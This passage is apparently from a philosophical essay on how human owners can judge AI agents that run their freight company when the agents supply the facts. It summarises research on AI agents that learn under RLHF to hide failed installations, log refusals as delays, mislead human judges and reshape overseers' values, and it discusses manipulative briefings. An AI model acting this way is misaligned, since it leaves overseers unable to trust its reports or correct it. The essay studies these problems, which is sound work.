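For three ranges and a bias of 1/20, this gives 2/15. For four it gives a negative number, so a fourth message is impossible.

With only these ranges to go on, the owners can reach a verdict far from the one they would reach with full information. If the best budget is $460,000, the agents report "middle" and the owners set $300,000. If it is $470,000, the agents report "high" and the owners set about $733,000. A $10,000 difference in the best budget therefore changes the budget the owners set by more than $430,000. On average, though, the three messages still remove about four fifths of the loss the owners would expect without a report.

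Communication ends when the bias reaches 1/4. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the cut-off between two messages as (1 − 4*b*)/2, which is zero when *b* = 1/4. Suppose the agents want $250,000 more than is best and can report only "low" or "high". If "low" covers only the very bottom of the scale, the owners set a budget near zero when they hear "low" and about $500,000 when they hear "high". Agents who know that the best budget is zero want $250,000, which is halfway between zero and $500,000. If the best budget is any higher, they prefer to report "high". A wider "low" range also fails, because agents near the top of it would rather report "high". The owners therefore learn nothing from the report and set $500,000 whatever the facts are.

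The agents lose from this too, since they would often do better if the owners could believe them. Choosing their words more carefully is not enough to make them believable. Blume and colleagues found an odd exception, in which random errors in transmission make some communication possible for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, because the owners respond less sharply to a message that an error might have produced.

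Owners could also announce in advance how they will respond to each possible report. Green (1982), in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, studied organizations that separate gathering information from making decisions, and assumed that the decision maker commits to her responses in this way. With only two possible actions and two possible observations, she either does as well as if she had seen the observation herself or gets no value from it. In more complicated cases, she may knowingly accept imperfect reports, and giving the informant better information can leave her worse off. Better brake sensors therefore might not help the freight owners if the agents are the only ones who read them.

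All these models assume that the agents report whatever serves their aims. An agent that always told the truth would report *t*, even if it wanted a bigger budget. The models therefore matter most if something pushes AI systems toward reports that win approval.

### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common method of training AI models to produce outputs that people rate highly. The ratings depend on what the raters can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what the AI did. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads the log. When an installation fails, the agent can suppress the error message. A rater who thinks a clean log is unlikely to hide a failure will prefer the clean log, so training teaches the agent to suppress error messages.

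Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the AI raises its rating by making the rater overestimate its work even more. Freight agents would be inflating their performance if they learned to log refusals as delays because the owners liked reports with no refusals. The paper also defines overjustification, in which the AI makes its good work more visible in a way that makes the work itself worse. The agents would be overjustifying if they kept sound trucks in the yard for hours to photograph every brake pad. Under the model's assumptions, an AI that looks best to the raters but isn't the best must inflate, overjustify or both, relative to an optimal AI that looks worse.

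Even if the trainers know exactly what the raters believe when they read a log, the ratings cannot show which of two outcomes the raters would prefer if both produce identical logs. The freight owners' reactions to reports of "scheduling delays" could never show the agents how much the owners care about refusals, because refusals look just like other delays in those reports.

Lang and colleagues relied on proofs and simulated raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead had 35 people judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They could read the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

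Training raised the rate at which human judges approved the outputs by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers, depending on the reward used, and by 14.3 points for programs. The outputs were hardly more often correct, but the judges became much more likely to accept wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

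The judges made a real effort, using the full three minutes on the answers and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on the earlier ones. But the trained model had become better at inventing evidence, choosing passages that supported its case and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that the judges wrote. Nobody had told the model to mislead people, and it did so far less when the researchers trained it on whether its outputs were correct, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior.

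These experiments used small models that are now old, and their judges had only minutes. The effect may differ considerably in size for current agents and for owners who can spend an afternoon on a report. Smyth and colleagues tested much newer models but had no human judges. Together, the two studies show that training can teach a model to win approval for wrong work, and that current agents often give misleading accounts of what they did. Neither study measured how often company owners would approve the wrong contract.

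### An organization that measures its own work

The circularity can also affect measures of how much work AI does. Suppose an AI developer publishes an index of the share of its research that its own model leads under human supervision, and has copies of that model do the rating. The index rises from 2% in spring to 25% in autumn.

People still run this imaginary company, but its index is circular in the way that troubles the freight owners, because the model does some of the company's work and copies of the model judge how much of that work it led. The figure may still be right, and any error could run in either direction. A rater that reads records of the work might credit the model with an idea that a researcher proposed in conversation, or might overlook a decision that the model made without explaining it. If the developer discloses who did the rating, readers can allow for such errors,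 although they cannot tell from the index how large the errors are. If the raters were equally generous in spring and autumn, the steep rise would be real even if both figures were too high. If they became more generous, part of the rise would come from the rating. Smyth and colleagues avoided much of this problem when they had one Claude model judge reports by others, because they gave the judge a list, taken from the transcripts, of the files each agent had missed.

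## Does a standard survive if no one can apply it?

The freight owners depend on the agents for the facts by which they would judge the agents. The argument that this leaves the standard intact has three premises:

1. The circularity is a fact about R, because it arises from the way the agents turn facts into reports.
2. R does not appear in the standard, which depends only on E(V, F).
3. A flaw in how people learn the facts cannot make a standard false or empty if the standard does not depend on how they learn them.

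If all three are true, the circularity cannot make the standard false (sorting actions wrongly) or empty (not sorting them at all).

The circularity is a fact about R. If a retired mechanic who lives opposite the depot starts telling the owners whenever a truck stays in the yard, the owners depend less on R and the circularity shrinks, but the new maintenance contract is as good or as bad as before.

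The second premise follows from the definition of the standard. That definition does include V, the facts and the way the owners judge, so it would be more troubling if the agents had shaped any of these. Suppose for now that they have not.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A will in a safe that nobody can open still leaves the house to someone, because its content depends on what its author wrote, not on who has read it. E(V, F), by contrast, is not written down anywhere, and fully informed people may not always reach a definite verdict. But that doubt would be just as strong if the agents were perfectly honest, so the circularity does not cause it.

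### Circular definitions and circular evidence

Some circular definitions do leave a standard without content. Suppose the company's founding document said that an action is within direction if the agents correctly report that it is. Nobody could use this definition to classify any action, however much they knew about trucks, because they would already need to know what "within direction" means. The freight test does not have this fault.

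Its problem is epistemic circularity, which is relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) distinguishes this from logical circularity, in which an argument's conclusion is one of its premises. Its example is sense perception. Someone checks many beliefs based on the senses, finds that 97% were true and concludes that the senses are reliable. The conclusion is not among the premises. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the investigator has to look, examine a photograph or read an instrument, and every method relies on the senses at some point.

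Alston points out that this dependence comes from the situation of human beings, not from the form of the argument or the meaning of its premises. Creatures with another way of finding out about goldfinches could avoid it. The freight company's circularity also depends on people's situation. The mechanics know why they held back the trucks without asking the agents, so they can compare that part of F with the log, while the owners at their desks cannot. A circularity that affects some people and not others cannot be part of what the standard means.

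Alston holds that an epistemically circular argument can still justify belief in its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that their eyes are reliable, they can be justified in believing the premises of the track-record argument for the reliability of the senses, and so also its conclusion. The argument still cannot persuade someone who doubts the senses, because they would not accept its premises. It is also impossible to finish justifying every belief used along the way, since the attempt soon leads back to where it began. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his overall position as "surprisingly divided".

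The mild part of the verdict does little to help the freight owners. Alston lets people trust what they see only if they have no overriding reason for doubt, and anyone who knows that AI agents sometimes report work they never did has a reason to doubt their logs. But the owners can check the logs without relying on the agents. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. The agents are not a basic source, because the owners could drive to the depot and look, whereas the senses probably are, because nobody can check them without using them.

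### A gauge certified by its own readings

An example introduced by Jonathan Vogel in 2000 shows what happens when nobody checks a gauge independently. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, and she has no other way of knowing how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes that the tank is full, notices that the gauge reads "full", and infers that the gauge is right. On the second day it reads one quarter, and she infers in the same way that it is right. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

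Roxanne has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable, even though each step looks reasonable. If the needle had been stuck at "full", she would also have counted ten out of ten. She needs an independent check, such as the dipstick suggested in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. The freight owners would make the same mistake if they compared last year's reports with last year's logs, found the same 400 scheduling delays in both, and concluded that the agents report accurately.

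Asking a source directly about its reliability is not much better. Barnett imagines an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor named Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. Every knave would say the same, and so would half the fools. If the three types were equally common, the answer would raise the chance that the stranger is a knight from 1/3 to only

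(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6) = 2/5.

Philosophers disagree about where such procedures go wrong. Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that nobody should trust a questionable source on any subject, including its own reliability. On that view, Roxanne's mistake came on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full. The freight owners would then need independent support both for what the agents write about brake pads and for any assurance that the logs are accurate. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that banning all reasoning like Roxanne's goes too far and that fairly modest restrictions are enough. An obvious restriction would be to accept only tests that the gauge could have failed.

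None of this changes how much fuel is in the tank. The agents' report also doesn't determine the fully informed verdict, whether that verdict only indicates what is good for the owners or constitutes it, a distinction Enoch draws.

### A criterion and a decision procedure

Moral philosophers have long argued about act utilitarianism, which says that the right action is the one that produces the most utility, or roughly the most well-being. Nobody can apply the theory with confidence, because nobody can trace all the consequences of an action into the distant future, and some critics reject it as useless for that reason. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these critics do not distinguish sharply enough between an account of what makes actions right and a procedure for making decisions. The theory could give the correct criterion of rightness even if people made better choices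 by following simple rules, such as keeping their promises.

For the freight owners, E(V, F) is the criterion. One possible decision procedure is to approve a contractor only after an outside inspector has passed its workshop. That procedure could be good even though the inspector never considers what fully informed owners would want. E(V, F) could also be the correct criterion even though the owners could not apply it by trying to imagine all 200 facts.

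Holly Smith's *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* (2012) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of being able to use a principle. People can use a principle in the narrow sense if they can derive an instruction from it. The broad sense also requires their beliefs to be true, so that the action they settle on is one they can perform and one that fits the principle. Smith imagines John, who wants to give his wife a card on their wedding anniversary but wrongly believes that it is today, so he can use his principle only in the narrow sense. She also imagines Molly, who wants to carry out her job responsibilities but doesn't know that they include opening a safe. Molly can tell herself to carry out her responsibilities, but she doesn't know which action would do that, so she cannot use her principle even in the narrow sense.

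An owner who believes the two-page report can conclude that her fully informed self would approve the contract, and vote accordingly. She can therefore use the standard in the narrow sense, even if the report has misled her. An owner who distrusts the report is in Molly's position, since she can't work out how to vote from "do what you would endorse if you knew everything". Smith's definition requires full belief, so even a strong suspicion about the answer is not enough. Narrow usability thus depends on how confident the owners are, although they need to be right to detect drift. A trusting owner loses the ability to use the standard in this sense when she begins to suspect, correctly, that the log is hiding something.

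### Three responses to an unusable principle

Smith's later book, *Making Morality Work* (2018), is about the demand that moral theories be usable. In a review of the book, Graham (2019) describes the three responses Smith considers, which Smith calls pragmatic, austere and hybrid.

On the pragmatic response, usability is a test of the principle itself, so an unusable principle must be rejected. The owners would replace E(V, F) with a standard they can apply, such as what they would endorse after reading both the agents' report and an inspector's findings. But to choose the substitute that would mislead them least, they would need to know where the agents' reports go wrong, which they have been unable to find out. Smith raises a similar problem for moral theories, where it is hard to identify the one that people could use without error.

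Supporters of the austere response keep the principle even if people cannot apply it, and treat the failure as "a defect in us, not a defect in the theory", a phrase of Smith's that Rosenqvist quotes in another review of *Making Morality Work*. Smith prefers this response when people are wrong about the facts. Owners misled by a report would have made the wrong decision but might not deserve blame. That could matter to them in an inquiry after an accident, but the unsafe trucks would still be on the road.

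The hybrid response keeps the principle and adds a ranked set of decision guides for people who cannot apply it directly. Smith prefers this response when people are ignorant or uncertain. The highest guide is the principle itself, the next is to choose the option with the highest expected value, and the lowest permits anything. People follow the highest guide they can use. Owners who knew all 200 facts would judge by them, and owners with trustworthy probabilities would compare the risks. Owners with neither might extend the present contract for three months while someone inspects the new workshop.

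Of the three, this suits the freight company best, because the owners keep a baseline and have a way to decide. But people can be uncertain about how to rank the guides. Smith adds rules for ranking them, then rules for ranking those rules, and so on. Clarke-Doane (2021) points out in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* that Smith concedes people who are uncertain at every level will still find nothing they can use. Graham suspects that uncertainty grows as the rules become more abstract. A company can stop this regress in a way that morality cannot, because its owners can vote for a ranking when they set the company up, and they would know what the ranking was even though it might be a poor one.

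### No rule always guides

Srinivasan (2015) argues in *Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege* that there is no standard people can always apply. Philosophers who want a rule that always guides action often tie it to the contents of the mind. They might argue that an owner may not know whether the contract is safe, but she can always tell whether she believes it is.

Srinivasan doubts this, partly because of an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Someone who only just feels cold may correctly believe that she feels cold. But people are not sensitive to tiny differences in warmth, so she could easily have believed the same thing if she were very slightly warmer and no longer felt cold. Her belief is true, but it is too close to error to count as knowledge. If people can fail to know even whether they feel cold, then for any condition there are cases in which they cannot know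 whether it holds. Every rule has some condition for applying it, so no rule can guide people in every case.

Many philosophers reject Williamson's argument, as Srinivasan acknowledges, but the owners can see the problem in a simpler case. A rule to accept any contract that two of the three owners have signed could fail to guide them if someone had forged a signature.

Srinivasan thinks a rule can guide people without guiding them every time. One of her examples is the rule of setting one more place at the Passover table than there will be guests. A host may not know that an extra guest is about to arrive, but the rule usually works. Even a rule whose condition nobody can check may be useful. Suppose people ought to buy a Ferrari today if and only if their lottery ticket will win tomorrow. They can't know whether it will win, but they know they will probably conform to the rule by not buying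 the car.

Objecting that E(V, F) sometimes fails to guide the owners is therefore not enough, because every alternative sometimes fails too. Decision procedures also sometimes fail to guide people, and Srinivasan argues that this threatens to make the distinction between criterion and procedure unprincipled. But the freight owners may know the facts and the odds only from the agents, whereas the Passover host usually knows how many people are coming and the ticket-holder knows the odds.

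### The case against an unreadable baseline

A moral theory might be true even if it is useless, but people choose a baseline for a purpose. The freight owners adopted E(V, F) to measure drift. Surveyors who had no way to find sea level would measure heights from something else. A critic can therefore accept all three premises and still reject the standard. It may be neither false nor empty, but it doesn't serve its purpose if the owners cannot determine what it requires.

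The reasons for wanting a usable moral theory strengthen this objection. Graham reports that Smith identifies four. Two are theoretical. Some philosophers think that morality is usable by nature, and others think it would be unfair if a morally successful life were not open to everyone. The other two concern results, because a usable theory might increase welfare or lead people to act in the best overall pattern. Smith argues that the austere response to error can satisfy the theoretical reasons. It cannot secure the results, but she does not count this against it, because no other response can either. The freight owners measure drift only for the sake of results, so they cannot set this failure aside.

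Rosenqvist suggests separating a theory's truth from its usefulness or importance, and counting both when judging how good it is. He notes that Newton's law of gravitation is false but still a good theory to some extent because it is useful. The freight standard could be the opposite case, correct but useful to no one.

A standard that the owners can't read could even do harm. If an owner objects to the new contract, the agents can reply that she would approve if she knew everything. She can't refute them, because they hold the facts. A test meant to protect her judgment from her ignorance would then help the agents override that judgment. Her actual refusal may be badly informed, but it is her own, and anyone can read it in the minutes. The owners can guard against this by using E(V, F) only to measure drift and never to overrule an actual refusal, though the complaint that they can't read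 it remains.

### What the owners can do with it anyway

One reply is that the standard defines error. Without E(V, F), the owners need another way to define a mistaken approval. They cannot use their recorded approvals, because those are the decisions being judged. Breakdowns and profits help, but a bad contract may have a lucky year. The owners can also reason about errors without knowing any particular informed verdict. If they receive identical reports about unsafe trucks and a muddled timetable, they will make the same decision in both cases, and at least one decision will be wrong if the informed verdicts differ. Still, a critic can fairly answer that knowing an error is possible is very different from finding it.

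The standard is more useful for ranking procedures. In the example of the 100 proposals, owners who approved everything the agents recommended decided 70 cases correctly. If an honest inspector had identified 10 of the 30 bad recommendations, they could have decided 80 correctly. More generally, owners who understand both sources and reason well cannot expect to do worse by having the inspector's findings in addition to the report, because they could always ignore the findings. They can know this without knowing the informed verdict on any proposal.

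This reasoning assumes that the agents do not change their reports once they know about the inspector. The owners also cannot use it to rank twenty pages from the agents against two pages from the inspector, since neither contains everything in the other. To compare those, they would need past cases in which the facts had come out. For example, if a lawsuit exposed everything relevant to 20 old decisions, the owners could count how often each procedure would have led them to the informed verdict.

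The owners can also know some of what E(V, F) requires without knowing all of F. If they learn that the new contractor has no license to repair brakes, they may know that they would refuse the contract whatever the other 199 facts were. In that case, E(V, F′) is a refusal for every set of facts F′ compatible with what they have learned.

An example from Graham suggests how the owners could know that they would accept something. In it, a person knows only that pressing a button is equally likely to produce more utility than doing nothing or to have no effect. Smith's definition implies that she cannot use utilitarianism, because she lacks a full belief about which action would produce the most utility. Graham thinks she obviously can, by pressing the button, and he takes this as evidence against the definition. Similarly, the freight owners could be confident that their informed selves would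 accept a free right to cancel the contract within 90 days, even if they had no idea whether they would need it.

Refusals are generally easier to establish this way than approvals. One bad enough fact can settle a refusal, but to be sure of an approval, the owners have to rule out every fact that could overturn it, including facts nobody has mentioned. So they can sometimes show that an action was outside direction, but rarely that one was within it.

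These replies answer the critic if at least some facts reach the owners independently of the agents. The owners could then tell what the baseline is in some cases and use it to improve their procedures. If no facts ever reached them independently, the standard would still be correct, but the critic would be right that it had no practical value.

### How thermometers improved

Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workshop marked its thermometers by its own standard. Chang (2004), in *Inventing temperature measurement and scientific progress*, describes how people improved these instruments even though they could not know the true temperatures beforehand.

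NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* explain what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a column of mercury. They need a law, X = f(Y), that connects the temperature X to the height Y, but they can't test the law without already knowing X. Similarly, the freight owners see R(F) and want to infer F.

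Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 °C in freezing water and 100 °C in boiling water, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the mixture's temperature. When he calculated 40 degrees, mercury came closest, at 38.6. However, he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton, among others, disputed this, so De Luc's test depended on a contested theory of heat.

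In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability. If two of them give different readings in the same situation, at least one is wrong, because a real temperature has only one value at a time. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 °C and another, made of a different glass, read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Regnault could therefore reject mercury at high temperatures without knowing the true temperature. He still used mercury thermometers to make a small correction in his air thermometer, because any error in their readings would hardly affect the result.

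Agreement did not prove that air thermometers were right. Two types of instrument could each pass Regnault's test and still disagree with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault had shown only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals. William Thomson later defined temperature without reference to any particular thermometer. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, he and James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast summarizes it as beginning from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

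The freight owners could borrow Regnault's test and drop any reporting method that repeatedly gives inconsistent results. If two reports on the same month give different numbers of trucks held back for repairs, at least one is wrong, and the owners know this without visiting the depot. The test would work reasonably well if the agents were merely careless, because a muddled log, like poor glass in a thermometer, produces errors that do not depend on whether anybody is checking.

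The comparison fails when the agents report strategically. Mercury expands the same way whether or not a physicist plans to reject it, but agents that want approval and know that the owners compare reports have a reason to make the reports agree. The easiest way is to write them all from the same misleading log, which would make the reports more consistent but no more accurate. The language models that Wen and colleagues trained to win human approval became better at arguing consistently for wrong answers, so a consistency test might well have favored them.

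The physicists also used melting ice and boiling water as fixed points, although they had to make sure that each always occurred at the same temperature. Anyone could watch ice melt without relying on the thermometer under test. For the freight owners, a fixed point could be a truck whose brakes they had measured themselves before asking the agents about it.

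## When the organization's influence enters the standard itself

The argument that the circularity leaves the standard intact assumes that the agents have not shaped the owners' values, the facts or the way the owners judge. That assumption may be false after several years of AI management. R would still not appear in the formula E(V, F), but it could have changed E, V and F.

Such a standard can still classify actions, but it is no longer independent of the agents. If they can change the owners' values, they can reduce measured drift to zero without changing their own behavior.

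### Values formed by years of reports

Suppose the owners handed the company over six years ago, when they wanted a steady income and no unsafe trucks on the road. Call their values on that day V₀. Every monthly report since then has opened with the share of loads delivered on time, followed by the names of customers who complained about late ones. Safety appears on the last page, as an insurance cost. Every figure is correct. By the sixth year, the owners are proud of the company's punctuality and think a mechanic who holds back a truck has let the company down. Call these values V₆.

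If somebody now told them all 200 facts about the new maintenance contract, including the nine refusals over worn brakes, they might approve it anyway. E(V₀, F) would then be a refusal and E(V₆, F) an approval, even though the facts are the same.

Full information corrects mistaken beliefs, but this change need not involve one. An owner may value punctuality because she believes punctual fleets have fewer accidents. If she is wrong, she will lose interest once she knows the accident figures, which F includes. But an owner who has simply come to want trucks to leave on time has no false belief for F to correct.

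The agents need not have planned any of this, though they may have had an incentive to do it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, partly because of what the systems do. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If the system is trained to maximize the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him yields a total of 100(*n* − 2) over *n* steps, which is positive whenever there are more than two steps.

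Freight agents trained on the owners' monthly satisfaction would face a similar trade-off. Teaching the owners to love punctuality might lower their satisfaction for a few months, while they still asked about brakes, and then raise it for years. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had already analyzed a related problem, in which an agent that is supposed to learn its values from people has a motive to interfere with what it learns.

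Influence can also improve people. If the monthly report had opened with how many hours each driver slept, the owners might have come to care about tired drivers, and many people would call that moral growth. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in an example, but not its mathematics, can make the same influence look desirable. So a formal description of how V₀ became V₆ may not be enough to show whether the owners have grown or been corrupted.

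### Categories that decide what counts as a fact

F means the facts themselves, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Reports can still affect F by changing the owners' values, because F contains only material facts and those values determine which facts are material. When a truck is held back for its brakes, owners with V₆ care only that it is late. The mechanics' reason for holding it was material under V₀ and no longer is, although nobody has hidden it. A list of 200 facts might shrink to 150 because the owners have stopped caring about the other 50.

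The agents' vocabulary can also become part of F. The same late departure can be both "a scheduling delay" and "a refusal to release an unsafe truck", and owners who know all the facts know that both descriptions are true. But a lawyer drafting the company's founding document might prefer to define F as "all entries in the company's risk register", because a court could check what the register contains. The agents keep the register and choose its categories, so R would then be part of the definition of the standard.

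Thresholds have the same effect. Suppose the agents class a truck as unsafe when its brake pads are thinner than 3 millimeters, and in the third year they lower the limit to 2. They can write "no unsafe truck left the yard" both before and after the change, though some trucks that left after it would have failed the earlier test. The owners can avoid this by stating these facts as measurements, such as pad thickness in millimeters and stopping distance in meters.

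Some material facts, such as whether the old contractor was "difficult to work with," are matters of judgment rather than measurement, and after six years the owners may have no other way to describe him. The standard can still stipulate that they know where the phrase came from, for instance that the agents first used it on the day of his third refusal. Adding a category's history to F is easy in the definition, because the standard assumes the owners have whatever information F contains. Finding out that history in practice is harder, because it is in the agents' files.

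### The order in which the owners learn the facts

The formula treats F as though the owner learned it all at once, but people learn one thing after another. An owner who reads the price first may take every safety problem as an objection to a good deal. If she starts with photographs of worn brakes, she may see the low price as a warning sign. If her verdict still depends on the order once she knows all 200 facts, E(V, F) has no single value. It should be E(V, F, *o*), where *o* is the order and manner in which she learns. Agents who choose *o* can then choose among the verdicts that full information allows, without withholding anything.

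Allowing briefings that give insight and excluding those that manipulate requires a way to tell the two apart. For ordinary facts, the owners can check the beliefs a briefing leaves them with. If they come away thinking the new contractor's brakes fail half as often as they do, the briefing has misled them, however fair it seemed. They have no such check on how much risk they should accept for more income if their own informed verdict determines the right answer.

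A more promising test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its subject. Suppose the agents propose a contractor by showing the owners a film of a spotless workshop, with cheerful mechanics and pleasant music, and the owners approve. If they would have approved any other contractor named in the same film, their approval reveals very little about this one.

This test misses some manipulation, however. One owner lost her brother in a workshop fire. The agents open her briefing, and only hers, with a true account of a small fire at the old contractor's premises. The same paragraph would hardly affect the other two owners, so the persuasion does depend on its content. She ought to know about the fire, but putting it first because of her brother is manipulative. The test also rules out some harmless attachments. The owners may feel loyal to the old contractor only because he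 was the first they hired, and would have felt equally loyal to anyone else. Few people would want to remove that loyalty from V.

### Briefings that approve of themselves

The owners could judge the briefing themselves once they are fully informed. Suppose they hear about costs first, approve the contract, and call the briefing excellent because it went straight to what mattered. If they had heard about the refusals first, they would have rejected the contract and praised that briefing for the same reason.

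Each of the two briefings leaves people with values or priorities by which that briefing looks good. They will almost certainly approve of whichever one they received, so their approval can't show which was better. Even people who had been successfully indoctrinated would approve, since part of successful indoctrination is that people are glad to have gone through it.

Disapproval is more informative than approval, because a process that changes people's minds usually also makes them think well of it. If the owners finish a briefing and complain that it steered them, that counts against it. The owners can make the test harder by describing both briefings, and the verdict each would produce, to people who have been through neither. But the owners themselves bring V₆ to that comparison.

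They could also try to use the briefing they would choose if ideally informed. But they would face the same problem, because they would first need to know which briefing makes them ideally informed.

If several fair briefings remain and lead to different verdicts, each owner has several possible informed selves, and it isn't clear which has authority. Some philosophers have considered a vote among a person's ideal selves. At the freight company, the result would depend on which briefings were included, and agents could dominate the vote by drafting 30 variants of the briefing that starts with costs.

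Another proposal lets the actual person choose which informed self to trust, on the grounds that once all of these selves are free of ignorance and error, the remaining choice is properly hers. This seems right for an owner deciding whether to run a small local firm or a national one. It is less convincing when the agents have spent six years influencing the person who chooses.

The owners could avoid choosing one fair briefing over another by requiring that all of them lead to the same decision. An action would be within direction only if every fair briefing led the owners to approve it, and outside direction only if every fair briefing led them to refuse it. Agents could then gain nothing by rearranging the facts. But some actions would be neither, and someone other than the agents would have to decide which briefings are fair.

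### Should the owners commission an inquiry?

Assuming full information can lead to the wrong verdict even if the agents have influenced nothing. Suppose the owners are deciding whether to pay an engineer $20,000 to inspect the trucks. Fully informed owners would already know the trucks' condition and would not want the inspection for themselves, so a standard based on that preference would wrongly reject it.

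In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when a theory explains something about the actual world by what would happen under different conditions, but changing the conditions also changes the thing being explained. G. E. Moore's account of ability is an example. On his account, people are able to do whatever they would succeed in doing if they chose to. Susan Wolf imagines someone attacked on a dark street who is so paralyzed by fear that she can't choose to scream. The victim would have screamed if she had chosen to, so Moore's account implies that she was able to, even though fear had taken away her ability to choose. In the freight case, the owners' ignorance is the reason for an inspection, but the standard stipulates that they are fully informed.

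Railton's adviser, who considers what the actual person should seek, is meant to avoid this problem but does so only partly. If the trucks are sound, she knows the engineer will find nothing, so she would tell her actual self to save the $20,000. If they are unsafe, she would advise repairing them at once without paying the engineer. She might still favor an inspection for its side effects, such as making the agents keep better logs. But she doesn't need the information it would provide, while the real owners may need it badly because they don't know whether the trucks are safe.

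Asking the adviser for a rule works better than asking for a single instruction. She must say what the owners should do whenever they receive a report like this one, using what she knows about such reports in general but not what she knows about these particular trucks. Suppose 10 in every 100 such reports conceal unsafe trucks, each case leads to $500,000 in accident costs, and an inspection would prevent those costs. Inspecting after all 100 reports costs $2 million and saves $5 million, so a rule of always inspecting is worth following even though 90 of the inspections find nothing.

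This makes the standard depend on R again, because "a report like this one" groups cases by what the agents write. The dependence is mostly harmless, since the adviser treats the reports as part of the owners' situation and doesn't have to believe them. If the agents began writing equally reassuring reports about more unsafe trucks, a larger share of the trucks with such reports would be unsafe, and the adviser would recommend more inspections. The real owners don't know that share, so they may still choose badly.

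The company therefore needs two versions of the test. It can apply the fully informed verdict directly to a maintenance contract, because the contract's merits don't depend on the owners' ignorance. An inspection's merits do, so the adviser has to judge a rule for such cases rather than the individual inspection. A 90-day trial of the new contractor is partly a contract and partly an inquiry, and judging it by a rule is safer. However, an action can pass the rule-based test and still turn out badly, because the best rule for owners with limited information was not best in that instance.

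### When a machine computes the verdict

Owners who can't read all the facts might ask a computer to work out what they would decide if they had read them. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gave an early and very ambitious version of this idea. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a way of identifying the right values instead of a list of them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

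*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) sets out Christiano's procedure. It starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which that simulated person spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the person arrives at. Nobody has to run the simulation to define its result, just as people can define the number of primes below an enormous number without counting them. The AI would try to approximate the result. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

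Suppose the freight agents build a modest version. They model each owner from six years of emails and approvals, and they use their own logs to fill a database meant to contain everything relevant to the contract. Even a flawless program would only calculate what owners with V₆ would decide given the facts the agents recorded. The simulated owners wouldn't learn the reason for the nine refusals even if they had 500 years to reflect instead of an afternoon, because that reason isn't in the database.

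If the owners treat the program's output as an estimate of E(V, F), the program can be wrong and the standard doesn't change. But if they define an action as within direction whenever the program approves it, the program can't be wrong about direction, and every gap in the agents' records becomes part of the standard. The same is true of any machine-run extrapolation, including coherent extrapolated volition, if people treat the machine's answer as correct by definition. Calling the output "the informed verdict" makes it easy to go from treating it as an estimate to treating it as the standard without noticing.

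Choices in building the program also matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's proposal hides decisions about values inside decisions about implementation. A simulated person who never feels hungry may reason more clearly but have less sympathy for people who suffer. The length of the simulation might also change the answer, and hardly anyone has intuitions about how long it should be. Whoever builds the freight program must similarly decide whether the simulated owners get tired, talk to drivers or consult one another. If these decisions change the verdict, whoever makes them has some control over it.

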